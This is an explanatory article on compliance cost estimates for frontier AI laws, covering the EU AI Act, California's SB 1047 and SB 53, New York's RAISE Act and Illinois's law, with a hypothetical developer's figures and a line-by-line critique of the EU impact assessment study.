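# Compliance cost estimates for frontier AI laws

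## What the laws require and what a cost estimate can measure

A compliance cost estimate is a figure for what it costs to obey a law. Governments, trade groups, think tanks and developers have published estimates for laws on frontier models, the most capable AI models. These estimates range from a few hundredths of a percent of a model's cost to tens of billions of euros, partly because the laws require different things and partly because the estimators count different costs.

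### The main laws

The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach. It covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. Under EU guidelines, a model that can generate language counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations (FLOP). According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider must draw up technical documentation, put a copyright policy in place, and publish a summary of the training content.

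The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its provider must also notify the Commission, assess and mitigate risks, report incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. The duty to assess risks is the hardest to price, because its extent depends on the state of the art. Article 55, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires providers to evaluate their models with up-to-date tools, including through documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Providers have had to comply since 2 August 2025. According to the news site EUbusiness, the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, and providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

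The Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers, while its safety and security chapter applies only to those with systemic-risk models. The European Commission says signatories get a "reduced administrative burden" compared with providers that prove compliance some other way. Adding the cost of following the Code to the cost of complying with the Act counts the same work twice. The Act also regulates high-risk AI systems, which are used in listed sensitive areas such as hiring or medical devices. Cost estimates for those rules do not cover the duties for general-purpose models.

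Legislative staff estimated the costs of California's SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. Newsom asked for expert advice, which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) gave in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The state then passed a lighter law, SB 53, which came into force in January 2026. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), SB 53 inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois.

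The three state laws share most of their text. Each applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A company that only uses or builds on another firm's model is not a frontier developer. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. "Large" frontier developers, whose revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks. They must regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

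The differences between the three matter for cost:

- California gives developers 15 days to report an incident. The statute, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation and charges developers no fee.
- New York's RAISE Act gives them 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers pay for the new oversight office in pro rata shares, and penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.
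- Illinois, whose governor signed its law on 6 July 2026, also has a 72-hour deadline, a pro rata fee and the same maximum penalties. It is the first state to require a yearly independent audit, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* points out. The fee starts in January 2027. The framework and audit duties start in January 2028.

The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on AI. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) describes how all three states have prepared for one by letting a developer follow a federal standard in place of certain state duties if a state agency recognises the standard as equivalent. President Trump has also ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they judge too burdensome, and DWT considers the New York and California laws prime targets. The duties that a cost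 estimate covers could therefore change even if no state amends its law.

### Five kinds of cost

People use "the cost of the law" for at least five different sums. Direct compliance cost is what a company spends on staff time, outside services and fees to meet its legal duties. Fees paid to a regulator are part of that cost, but are worth listing separately because they are also government revenue. The government's own spending covers the officials who receive reports, write rules and bring cases. Penalties are what companies pay for breaking the law. Indirect cost is any loss the law causes other than compliance spending, such as a delayed release, an abandoned project or a move to another jurisdiction.

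A hypothetical company, Larkspur, shows how much estimates of compliance cost can differ depending on what they include. Larkspur has revenue of $4 billion a year, releases one frontier model a year at a training cost of $400 million, and operates in a state with a law like that of Illinois. Six employees work on the framework, the reports and the risk assessments, at $400,000 each, and four of them did the same work before the law existed. The company also pays an auditor $800,000 and outside lawyers $300,000. The state agency spends $3 million a year on the law and charges this equally to six large developers, including Larkspur. Larkspur also delays its new model by three weeks to finish an assessment, when the model would have earned a profit of $8 million a week.

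| Kind of cost | How the figure arises | Amount in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Direct compliance cost, without the regulator's fee | Six staff, auditor, lawyers | $3.5 million in all; $1.9 million more than before the law |
| Fee to the regulator | One sixth of $3 million | $0.5 million |
| Government's own spending | The agency's budget for the law | $3 million before fees; nothing after them |
| Penalties | Maximum for one first and one later violation | Nothing if Larkspur complies; up to $4 million if it does not |
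| Indirect cost | Three weeks' lost profit | Up to $24 million; much less if customers simply wait |

Every figure in the table is a valid measure of some kind of cost. A state senator could say that the law costs the taxpayer nothing. An opponent could add $3.5 million, $0.5 million and $24 million and say that it costs Larkspur $28 million. A supporter could count only the new spending and the fee, and say that it costs $2.4 million.

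Two of the five are easy to misuse. The fee and the agency's spending are largely the same dollars, so a total for society should count them only once. Penalties apply only to companies that break the law, so even a large maximum fine doesn't measure what compliance costs. The EU can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, as Prović (2025) notes in *From Code to Compliance*. For Larkspur that would be $120 million, about thirty times its total spending on compliance.

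Indirect cost is the largest and least certain item in the example. Invoices and payroll records document spending on auditors and staff, but there is no similar record of sales lost to a delayed launch. An estimator has to argue that the law caused the delay and that the customers did not come back. Prović, who works at the EU's AI Office, mentions that providers have threatened to delay launches in Europe, but such threats are weaker evidence of indirect cost than actual delays.

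### Who produces estimates, and why

European Commission staff write impact assessments, which are official studies of expected costs and benefits, for major proposals. They generally estimate the costs to business with the standard cost model, which multiplies the time and price of each required task by how often firms must do it. The governments and members of parliament who read the assessment will amend the proposal, so the figures describe a draft.

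Fiscal committees in US state legislatures want to know whether the state can afford a bill, so their analyses estimate its cost to the government's own budget. In California, that means the cost of work by bodies such as the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General. A low estimate is no evidence that companies will pay little. US federal agencies come closer to measuring private costs. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency that wants to collect the same information from ten or more people or firms must first estimate how many hours they will need to supply it. The Act binds only federal agencies, so the state laws do not trigger this requirement.

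Trade associations publish estimates mostly to influence a vote, and they tend to count the whole burden on their members, including indirect costs. Think tanks work both for and against regulation, and their methods vary widely. Developers know best what they spend because they have the payroll records and invoices, but they publish little of this information and have a stake in the resulting figure. An estimate's source doesn't make it wrong, but it suggests what the estimator may have left out. For instance, a fiscal analysis may omit private costs, and a trade association may not subtract the cost of work its members were already doing.

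### Questions to put to any figure

Six questions apply to every estimate: whose costs does it measure, what baseline does it measure them against, what unit are the costs per, how many firms does it cover, what are the costs a share of, and which version of the law does it use?

Once the five kinds of cost are separated, it is usually easy to tell who pays each one, though the wording of a law can be misleading. New York's statute charges developers for the "direct and indirect costs" of administering the Act, but "indirect costs" here means the regulator's overhead, not the cost of delayed releases.

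The cost of a law is only what companies spend above the baseline, which is what they would have done and spent without the law. The baseline matters a great deal here because the legislatures of California and New York both wrote into their laws a finding that the major developers already publish frontier AI frameworks voluntarily. They also found that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently, so the gap between existing practice and the new requirements will differ from firm to firm. However, current practice may overstate the baseline, because without the law a company could drop a voluntary practice when money or time runs short.

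Each new law also changes the baseline for estimating the cost of the next. Morrison Foerster advises developers preparing for the Illinois law to start by listing the documents they wrote for California or New York. An estimate that adds up the cost of a full framework in each of the three states will count much of the same work three times. Developers do have extra work where the states' requirements differ, and Bommasani and colleagues call harmonisation between states critical to reducing the burden on them.

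Compliance costs are hard to express in a single unit because the duties follow different schedules. The state laws require a transparency report with every new or substantially modified frontier model, a framework review every year, a summary of internal risk assessments every three months by default, and an incident report only when something goes wrong. Converting a cost per model into a cost per year requires an assumption about the number of releases. First-year figures also include one-time setup work.

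Estimating the cost to a whole economy requires knowing how many firms a law covers, which is hard to determine. According to Prović, the drafters of the Code of Practice expected its safety chapter to apply to between 5 and 15 providers at any time, while the 10^25 threshold would have caught about 33 models in July 2025. She treats the difference as a sign that the threshold reaches too far. That may well be true, but the first figure counts companies and the second counts models, and a single company can have several. The number of models above the threshold is also growing. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The total cost does not always rise in proportion to the number of companies.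 Six companies like Larkspur would together spend $14.4 million on new work and fees, but thirty would spend $60 million rather than $72 million, because they would share the same $3 million agency bill.

A cost expressed as a percentage depends on the total it is divided by. Larkspur's $2.4 million is 0.06% of its revenue and 0.6% of what it spent to train its model. The opponent's $28 million is 0.7% of revenue and 7% of the training cost. All four percentages are correctly calculated for the same company and year, but the highest is more than 100 times the lowest.

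Bills change faster than the estimates attached to them. Staff of a California State Assembly committee recorded that SB 53 no longer required independent audits from 2030, and that its revenue threshold for large developers had risen from $100 million to $500 million. New York's bill originally covered only models with computing costs above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The final version follows California's definition, carries lower fines than first proposed and, unlike earlier drafts, requires no third-party audit. Larkspur's $800,000 for an auditor therefore belongs in an estimate for an early draft of either state's bill, but not for either law as it now stands. In Illinois, it belongs in an estimate for 2028 but not for 2027.

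## Reading a fiscal analysis: SB 1047 and SB 53

The appropriations analyses of California's SB 1047 and SB 53 cover what the state would spend on lawyers, analysts, IT staff and consultants, but give no figure for developers' compliance costs. Anyone estimating those costs still needs to understand the analyses, partly because the state's workload costs are easily mistaken for the cost of the law, and partly because some states recover the money from developers.

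### How the state arrives at a figure

In California, a bill that would cost the state money goes to the appropriations committee of each house. The agencies that would do the work report how many staff and how much outside help they would need. Committee staff condense the reports into a page or two and name the fund the money would come from. For most of the work under SB 1047 and SB 53, that is the General Fund, the state's main account.

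Committee staff often give their own rounded range alongside the agency's estimate. Both bills proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) puts the cost of planning it in the "high hundreds of thousands of dollars to low millions", while the Government Operations Agency, which would run the project, had estimated $2.5 million. The agency's number is more precise, but agencies have a reason to estimate high, since they must do the work with whatever money the legislature provides.

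Fiscal analyses use some stock phrases. A "minor and absorbable" cost is for work that an agency can do with its existing staff and no new money. "Unknown but potentially significant" means that staff have no estimate, so a reader who adds up only the lines with dollar figures counts these costs as zero. A "cost pressure" is spending that a bill makes more likely without requiring it. Court costs are usually described this way because California does not fund its courts by caseload. New cases may cause delays or lead the courts to ask for more money.

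Committees set the more expensive bills aside in a "suspense file" and decide on them together at a later hearing. The Senate committee voted 7 to 0 on 6 May 2024 to put SB 1047 on its file and passed an amended version ten days later, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024). The committees publish little explanation of their decisions. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *Suspense File* (2024) lists each bill from the 15 August 2024 hearing on one line, with an outcome such as "Do pass as amended" or "Hold in committee". Amendments made at this stage can leave the committee's estimate out of date.

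### SB 53 before and after its last amendments

The Assembly committee heard SB 53 on 20 August 2025. Under the version it considered, the Attorney General, who heads the Department of Justice, would receive reports of safety incidents, publish annual summaries and enforce the law. The department told the committee that it could not take on this work with its existing resources. It expected to spend about $1.1 million in the fiscal year 2025–26 and $2 million a year after that, on consultants and eight posts for attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. The $2 million comes to $250,000 per post, including the consultants. The first-year figure is probably lower because the fiscal year ends in June and the law would have applied for only half of it.

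The other large number in the analysis is the $2.5 million for CalCompute. The Government Operations Agency could not provide a breakdown, so nobody outside the agency can check how many contractors it assumed or at what rates. The two numbers add up to $4.5 million, but more than half of that would be a one-time expense for planning a computing cluster, which is unrelated to regulating developers. Other costs have no estimate, including the Labor Commissioner's work on whistleblower cases, any court cases, and the University of California's costs if it ends up running CalCompute.

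The bill changed substantially on 5 September. The California Legislature's Assembly floor analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the amendments and gives new estimates. The Office of Emergency Services might need "low millions" of dollars a year, and possibly a significant one-time sum for IT. The Department of Technology might need hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. The Department of Justice's cost became "unknown but potentially significant", with a minimum in the low hundreds of thousands if it hired staff to bring cases. The CalCompute estimate stayed the same.

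| Amendment | Effect on the state's estimate | Effect on developers' costs |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, not the Attorney General | Adds low millions a year for the Office; the Justice figure of $2 million disappears | Little, since developers still have to report |
| The Department of Technology advises on the law's definitions each year; the Attorney General can no longer change them by regulation | Adds hundreds of thousands a year | None directly |
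| Developers send the state confidential summaries of risk assessments for internal use instead of publishing the assessments | Part of the Office's low millions | Less material to prepare for publication, but regular summaries to write |
| No independent audits from 2030 | No separate figure; the Attorney General no longer has audit summaries to handle | Saves an auditor's fee every year from 2030 |
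| Revenue threshold for large developers rises from $100 million to $500 million | No separate figure | Companies between the two thresholds have only lighter duties |
| Maximum penalty falls from $10 million to $1 million | No separate figure | None for a company that complies |

The audit requirement shows the gap between public and private costs most clearly. Dropping it would save Larkspur, the hypothetical developer, the $800,000 a year it pays an auditor, but the state's estimate never included that money. For audits, the estimate covered only the Attorney General's work on the auditors' summaries, and the department gave no separate figure for that work. The higher revenue threshold also freed some companies from most of their duties, but it didn't visibly change any agency's figure, because neither analysis ties its estimates to a stated number of developers.

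It is unclear whether the amendments raised or lowered the state's own costs. The August analysis had a single figure for oversight, $2 million a year. The September ranges could total less than that or about twice as much, depending on what "low millions" means.

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) covers the same September version but has different numbers. It correctly says that incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, but its fiscal section repeats the August estimate, including $2 million a year for the Department of Justice to set up the reporting system and review the reports. A reader can catch this kind of error by comparing the duties in the fiscal section with those in the bill summary. If the fiscal section budgets for one agency to do work that the bill assigns to another, the figures come from an earlier draft.

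### SB 1047 before and after it lost its regulator

The estimates for SB 1047 were larger because the bill would have created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), the news organisation's page of official analyses of the bill, contains four successive estimates.

| Analysis | Oversight of developers | CalCompute |
|---|---|---|
| Senate committee, May 2024 | Over $7 million one-time and over $9 million a year, for oversight and CalCompute together | Included in the oversight figures |
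| The same committee, after amendments on 16 May | "Significant" one-time and ongoing costs, for both together | Included in the oversight figures |
| Assembly committee, 7 August | $5 million to $10 million a year | $7.5 million in the first year, then $7.4 million a year |
| Assembly floor, 19 and 22 August, without the Division | "Unknown but potentially significant" | Potentially significant, and only if the legislature funds it |

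As of May, the Department of Technology was to run both the Division and CalCompute. It wanted 26 positions, two of them temporary, but did not say how many would regulate developers. The committee's amendments then removed several of the Division's responsibilities. The revised analysis described the costs only as "significant", so there is no way to tell how much the amendments saved.

In the May analysis, staff also estimated costs without knowing how many cases there would be. A courtroom costs about $8,300 a day, so four two-day perjury trials would cost $66,400. For county jails, staff assumed that one person a year would receive a three-year sentence, at $29,000 a year, for a total of $87,000. Yet they put the potential cost to counties in the "hundreds of thousands of dollars". Costs would reach that level only if courts convicted at least two or three people a year of lying in their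 compliance certificates, and only a handful of firms train such models.

By 7 August, the estimate for the Division, its supervising board and CalCompute had risen to between $12.4 million and $17.4 million a year after the first year. Enforcement by the Department of Justice would add high hundreds of thousands to low millions of dollars. Changes to the bill since May had placed the Division in the Government Operations Agency, under a board, and required it to update the definition of a covered model every year. Hiring was also a problem because, as the Department of Technology noted, private employers often pay AI specialists two or three times as much as the state does. The department budgeted $6 million for outside consultants in CalCompute's first year. The two agencies' figures also differ in quality. The department broke down its CalCompute estimate by posts, consultants and training,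 while the Government Operations Agency gave only a range whose upper end is twice the lower.

The amendments of 19 August removed the Division from the bill but kept much of its work. The Government Operations Agency would issue regulations and guidance, with the board's approval, and the Attorney General would receive incident reports and compliance statements. The bill's cost to the state probably fell, because the state would no longer have to run a separate office or accredit auditors. However, the new analyses give no dollar estimate for any agency, so we don't know how much the state would save.

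For developers, at least one cost moved the other way. The same amendments brought forward the yearly independent audit from 2028 to 2026. On Larkspur's figures, two more years of audits would have cost $1.6 million. Anyone who took the shrinking fiscal estimate as a sign of lighter regulation would have missed this. (Other amendments did make the bill lighter, for example by replacing certification under penalty of perjury with an ordinary statement of compliance.)

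The Senate floor analysis of 28 August still included $5 million to $10 million a year for running the Division and the jail costs for a perjury provision, though both had been removed from the bill. The version that staff prepared on 10 October, after Governor Newsom's veto, repeated these costs. It is the last official document on SB 1047, but it is a poor source for the cost of the final bill. The Assembly's analysis of 22 August describes the final bill best, but it gives no total cost.

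### When developers pay for the regulator

A cost to the state can become a cost to developers if the law lets the regulator charge them fees, as SB 1047 did until August 2024. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the bill provided for fees high enough to cover the reasonable costs of the Division's work, including a fee for each compliance certificate. If five developers had equally split an annual budget of $5 million to $10 million, each would have paid $1 million to $2 million a year.

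The August appropriations analysis listed the Division's budget as a General Fund cost and did not mention the fees. An earlier version of the bill had placed the account for the fees inside the General Fund, so readers can't tell from that label alone whether taxpayers or developers would have paid. Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, wrote that models large enough to fall under the bill did not yet publicly exist, so there might have been no developers to charge at first, and the state might have had to cover the Division's first costs itself.

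A proposed California ballot initiative would have addressed this problem with a loan. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the legislature on the budget, and the Department of Finance reviewed the initiative in a joint letter of 20 January 2026. It would have set up a seven-member AI safety commission with much more power than any agency has under SB 53. The commission would have registered frontier AI companies, certified their safety plans every year and, in limited circumstances, delayed increases in their systems' capabilities. The letter puts the cost to the state at tens of millions of dollars a year.

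Companies would generally cover that cost through registration fees, penalties and a yearly charge. The charge could be up to 0.5% of California revenue for most companies, but would depend on research spending in the state for some. If registration fees were too low to get the commission started, the state could lend it up to $10 million, to be repaid with interest.

The 0.5% rate is a maximum. At that rate, the commission would have to regulate companies with a combined $6 billion of California revenue to raise $30 million a year. If their combined revenue were higher, it could charge a lower rate. If Larkspur earned a quarter of its $4 billion in California, it would pay at most $5 million a year, ten times the regulator's fee in the earlier example. Larkspur would also have to write the safety plan and answer the commission's questions, but the letter does not estimate the cost of that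 work. It mentions that companies might move research or investment elsewhere, but only because this would affect tax revenue, and it calls the outcome uncertain.

In New York and Illinois, large developers share the regulator's costs pro rata, so the regulator's budget also helps in estimating private costs. Dividing the budget by the number of companies sharing it gives the average fee. Under SB 53, California taxpayers pay to administer the law.

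### Where California does estimate private costs

Fiscal analyses sometimes include compliance costs because the state itself has to obey the law. AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, would have applied to public bodies that use such systems. StateScoop reported that the appropriations analysis included more than $40 million in one-time costs and $24 million a year for the University of California's health system, for audits, administration, training and system changes. The State Controller's Office expected to need more than $1 million a year for new staff. A private hospital group could use the university's figures as a rough guide to its own costs. No such guide exists for SB 53, because its main duties fall on companies that train frontier models, not on the public bodies that use them.

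The SB 53 analyses include arguments about private costs from interested parties, none of whom put a figure on compliance. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported the bill and wrote that it would "formalize practices" that it and many other developers already followed. If so, the law would add little to those developers' costs. Anthropic also argued that without the law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety programmes. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected that summaries of internal risk assessments every three months were unnecessary and that a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error was excessive.

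Assembly staff called SB 1047's requirements "not onerous", partly because the bill would cover only models costing more than $100 million to train. That threshold supports a claim that compliance would cost little relative to the training budget, but it does not establish the amount. The Chamber of Commerce predicted "high compliance costs", but the passage that staff printed contains no figure either. The Chamber turned to Encina Advisors (2024), a consultancy, for a separate economic analysis of the bill.

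California requires more economic analysis for regulations than for bills. When a state agency proposes a regulation with an economic impact of more than $50 million in a year, it must estimate the costs and benefits for businesses and individuals and send the assessment to the Department of Finance. The California Privacy Protection Agency had to do this for a package of rules on automated decision-making, cybersecurity audits and risk assessments. In 2024 it estimated that businesses would spend about $3.5 billion on the package in the first year. The agency later narrowed the rules, so that figure, like the early estimates for SB 53, applies to an earlier draft.

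The legislature can impose the same duties by statute without such an estimate. This is why California has an official figure for the private costs of a privacy regulation but not for those of SB 53. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services to adopt regulations, but these would probably not trigger the full assessment. Even the $14.4 million a year for six companies like Larkspur is far below the $50 million threshold. The rule works well for regulations that affect thousands of businesses but much less well for those that affect a few very large ones.

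### From the estimate to the budget

After a law passes, agencies have to request money to implement it, and their requests provide a first check on the estimates in the earlier appropriations analysis. For SB 53, these requests appear in the Governor's January 2026 budget proposal, which the legislature's budget committees reviewed in the spring.

| Agency | Estimate in the Assembly's September 2025 analysis | Request for 2026–27 |
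|---|---|---|
| Office of Emergency Services | Low millions a year, plus possible one-time costs | $618,000 a year and two posts |
| Department of Justice | Unknown; at least low hundreds of thousands if it hires staff | $2.2 million, then $2.1 million a year, and eight posts |
| Department of Technology | Hundreds of thousands a year | One permanent post, plus $360,000 once for temporary staff and consultants |

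The first two rows come from the Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) and the third from the same committee's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026). Together, the agencies asked for eleven posts and about $3.2 million for 2026–27, then about $2.7 million a year, plus the salary of the Department of Technology's new manager in every year. If California passed on the first-year cost to six large developers, as New York and Illinois would, each would pay a little over $500,000.

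The Office of Emergency Services asked for much less than the September analysis suggested, and the Department of Justice asked for much more. The department wanted the same eight positions as in August 2025, although it no longer had to run the incident reporting system. The outdated figures in the Senate's floor analysis were closer to the department's request than the Assembly's updated ones. The department may have kept its original staffing plan, or enforcement may need more people than Assembly staff assumed.

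Budget staff described the Justice request as roughly consistent with earlier estimates, but made an exception for the Office of Emergency Services. The Governor's administration had told them that late amendments kept the Office's costs out of the fiscal analysis. The Assembly's floor analysis did include a range for the Office but, unlike the August estimate for Justice, cited no figure from the agency. Such a range deserves less weight than a request that specifies positions and dollar amounts.

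The $3.2 million is what the agencies said they needed, not the amount the state granted. In March 2026, staff recommended leaving the Emergency Services and Justice requests open, and in April they recommended approving the Department of Technology's. The Assembly Budget Committee's *Floor Report of the 2026-27 Budget* (2026) describes the final agreement that legislative leaders reached in June. The enacted amounts in the final budget are a better measure of SB 53's cost to the state than the requests.

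## Pricing each duty: the EU AI Act impact assessment

California's fiscal analyses don't estimate what developers would pay. The European Commission did estimate private costs when it proposed the AI Act in April 2021, but only for high-risk AI systems. It published a study by outside experts that put the cost of meeting the Act's requirements at about €29,000 for a typical system. The study also estimated that a new quality management system, meaning a company's documented procedures for designing, testing and correcting its products, would cost up to €330,000. The Commission's own impact assessment used that study's numbers but arrived at €6,000 to €7,000 per system, plus a few thousand euros for verification.

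### The standard cost model

Both estimates come from the standard cost model. The estimator splits a law into tasks and prices each one with the same formula:

Cost per year = (hours × hourly wage + purchases) × times per year × number of firms

Larkspur, the hypothetical developer, pays $400,000 a year per employee, or about $200 an hour. If its staff need 40 hours to write each summary of internal risk assessments, and a lawyer charges $2,000 to check it, one summary costs $10,000. Four summaries a year cost $40,000, and six similar companies would pay a total of $240,000 a year. The estimator does this for every task, adds up the results and subtracts the cost of anything the firms would have done without the law.

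The method suits paperwork, because most companies fill in a form in much the same way. It works less well when a law demands a result, such as a "robust" system, because the estimator has to guess what a company would do to achieve it and how many hours that would take. The formula also has no term for indirect costs.

### The five requirements and the 17 percent

Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, applied the model to a hypothetical AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They worked for CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. They took five requirements from the Commission's 2020 White Paper, so their figures are for an even earlier version of the rules than the 2021 proposal.

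The hours come from a reference table that the German government developed with its Federal Statistical Office. It lists standard times for office activities such as filling in forms, checking data and holding meetings, with longer times for more complex work. Renda and colleagues decided which activities each requirement would involve, how complex they would be and how often they would occur. For example, they assumed the authorities would audit a company's records every other year. They used a wage of €32 an hour, Eurostat's average for the information and communication sector.

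| Requirement | Hours | Cost of hours at €32 | Staff posts and purchases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 86.3 | €2,763 | None priced | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | 37.2 | €1,190 | €3,200 for 5% of a data officer's time | €4,390 |
| Information for users | 113.3 | €3,627 | None priced | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | 27.0 | €864 | €6,400 for 10% of a data scientist's time, €500 for software | €7,764 |
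| Robustness and accuracy | 79.2 | €2,533 | €3,200 for 5% of a data scientist's time, €5,000 for security testing | €10,733 |
| Total | 343.0 | €10,977 | €18,300 | €29,277 |

The rows and columns add up correctly, and €29,277 is 17.2% of €170,000, which is the source of the widely quoted 17 percent figure. That figure applies only to a high-risk system made by a company that does not already meet any of the requirements. CEPS explained this in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), after another think tank used the percentage to calculate a cost of €31 billion for the European economy.

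The total looks more precise than it is. Timed activities account for little more than a third of it, and the rest is staff posts and purchases, for which the German table has no standard values. Renda and colleagues acknowledge that human oversight does not fit the standard tables well, because it can mean anything from a stop button to a person who reviews every decision. They assumed it would take a tenth of a data scientist's time. Assuming a fifth would have added €6,400 to the total, more than the combined cost of all the hours for training data and record-keeping.

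Some of the smaller inputs are also questionable:

- The team priced external security services at €200 an hour for 30 hours and wrote down €5,000, although the product is €6,000. They put penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the system, at a further €5,000 to €10,000, but counted only €5,000 for both.
- The summary table describes the €500 for software as a purchase of data. No amount for buying data appears under the training data requirement, even though the team expected some companies to need more of it.
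- The hours for user information include 30 for answering queries. The column heading reads "per month", but the total counts them once. If the 30 hours really are monthly, a full year would cost €10,560 more.

The wage of €32 an hour drew the most criticism. At a workshop in October 2020, most of the experts said it was too low for people who work on AI. The team kept it because the critics came from richer countries and the figure was meant as an EU average. A wage of €64 an hour would double the cost of the hours and staff posts and bring the total to about €53,000, or 31% of the reference system's cost. The true percentage would be lower, since the higher wage would also make the system more expensive to develop.

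The estimate leaves out legal advice, although companies said they would need it for every requirement. Advisers quoted between €250 and €1,600 an hour, but nobody could say how many hours a system would take. Twenty hours would cost between €5,000 and €32,000, so including legal advice could more than double the total. The estimate also leaves out the cost of redesigning a system so that its decisions can be explained, and of storing the data companies must keep.

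### What the percentage is a share of

Renda and colleagues based the €170,000 cost of their reference system on a range of €5,000 to €250,000 for a customised AI system, which they found on two commercial websites. They argue that the exact value is secondary, because the experts who checked the compliance costs had the same reference system in mind. They count a system that costs €340,000 as two units, with twice the compliance cost of the reference system.

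Applying the 17% to other systems works only if compliance costs rise in proportion to development costs. Some, such as testing costs, probably do, but others hardly change, because reading the law takes as long for a cheap system as for an expensive one. If the full €29,277 were a fixed cost, it would be 59% of the price of a €50,000 system and 3% of the price of a €1 million one. The 17% is therefore most reliable for systems that cost about as much as the reference system.

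The percentage also compares a yearly cost with a one-time cost. The team describes the €29,277 as annual, but a company develops a system once. If only the staff posts recur, at €12,800 a year, and the system stays in use for five years, compliance would cost about €80,000 in total, or 47% of the development cost. An estimator using a percentage should first decide whether it covers one year or the product's whole life.

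### Proving compliance

Some companies must also show an independent "notified body" that they have met the requirements. Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of two ways of doing this, both modelled on the EU's rules for medical devices.

In a type examination, the notified body tests a single product. The company first spends 150 hours on technical documentation, a figure the team took from an estimate for laptops. At €32 an hour, this costs €4,800. The notified body then charges €18,200 for review, testing and audit, which brings the total to €23,000, or 13.5% of the reference system. The study's hours and rates produce €18,200, but the amounts printed for the five requirements add up to only €14,400, so a reader who wants the cost of checking one requirement would need to recalculate it from the hours. The examination would cost less, at €16,800, for a product that already undergoes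 another safety assessment, because the company could combine some of the work.

Companies probably could not use this cheaper route. Experts told the team that notified bodies rarely if ever carry out type examinations of medical software. The bodies lack the expertise, exhaustive software testing is nearly impossible, and they fear legal consequences if they miss a defect. That leaves the second route, in which the notified body audits the company's quality management system and reviews the documents for each product.

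The figures for this route come mainly from Koen Cobbaert, a health software specialist at Philips, who described a company with 100 employees that brings one medical device to market. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the workshop considered his figures the most realistic. That support is useful, but the group was small, and medical devices are among the most heavily regulated products in Europe.

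| Item | Company with no quality management system | Company that upgrades an existing one |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up or upgrading the system | €80,100–160,100 | €5,380 |
| Staff training and documents for the system | €4,800 | €4,270 |
| Audit of the system | €32,550–65,100 | €32,550–65,100 |
| Information security system and its audit | €62,550 | €62,550 |
| Documents and review for one product | €13,000–37,500 | €13,000–37,500 |
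| Total one-off cost | €193,000–330,050 | €117,750–174,800 |
| Yearly cost afterwards | €71,400 | €71,400 |

The totals are correct, but the study's table has its two column headings swapped, so companies with a system appear to pay more than companies without one. The accompanying text makes clear which column is which.

The yearly cost estimate is too high for companies that already have a system. It consists of €9,000 for an annual audit and €62,400 for one full-time employee who maintains the system. Renda and colleagues write that for companies with an existing system, this maintenance is indistinguishable from what they do anyway, yet their table lists the full amount for companies with and without one. By their reasoning, a company that already has a system would pay only an extra €9,000 a year.

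A new quality management system costs €117,450 to €230,000. The price often quoted, including by CEPS, is €193,000 to €330,000, but that range also covers the documents and review for one product and an information security system that the team expected to become best practice. A company needs only one quality management system, however many products it makes. With five high-risk products, it would pay €180,000 to €292,550 once for both systems, or about €36,000 to €58,500 per product, plus the cost of documents and review for each.

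Small companies have fewer products to spread the cost over. The team assumed that half of most one-off costs don't vary with company size, and that even the smallest firm needs the full-time employee. For a firm with no existing system, this gives a first-year cost of €216,000 to €319,000 with 50 employees and about €177,000 to €252,000 with ten. The second estimate is hard to believe, since a ten-person firm would be unlikely to assign a tenth of its staff to maintaining procedures. It would more likely hire a part-time consultant or stay out of high-risk products, as some firms told the team they might.

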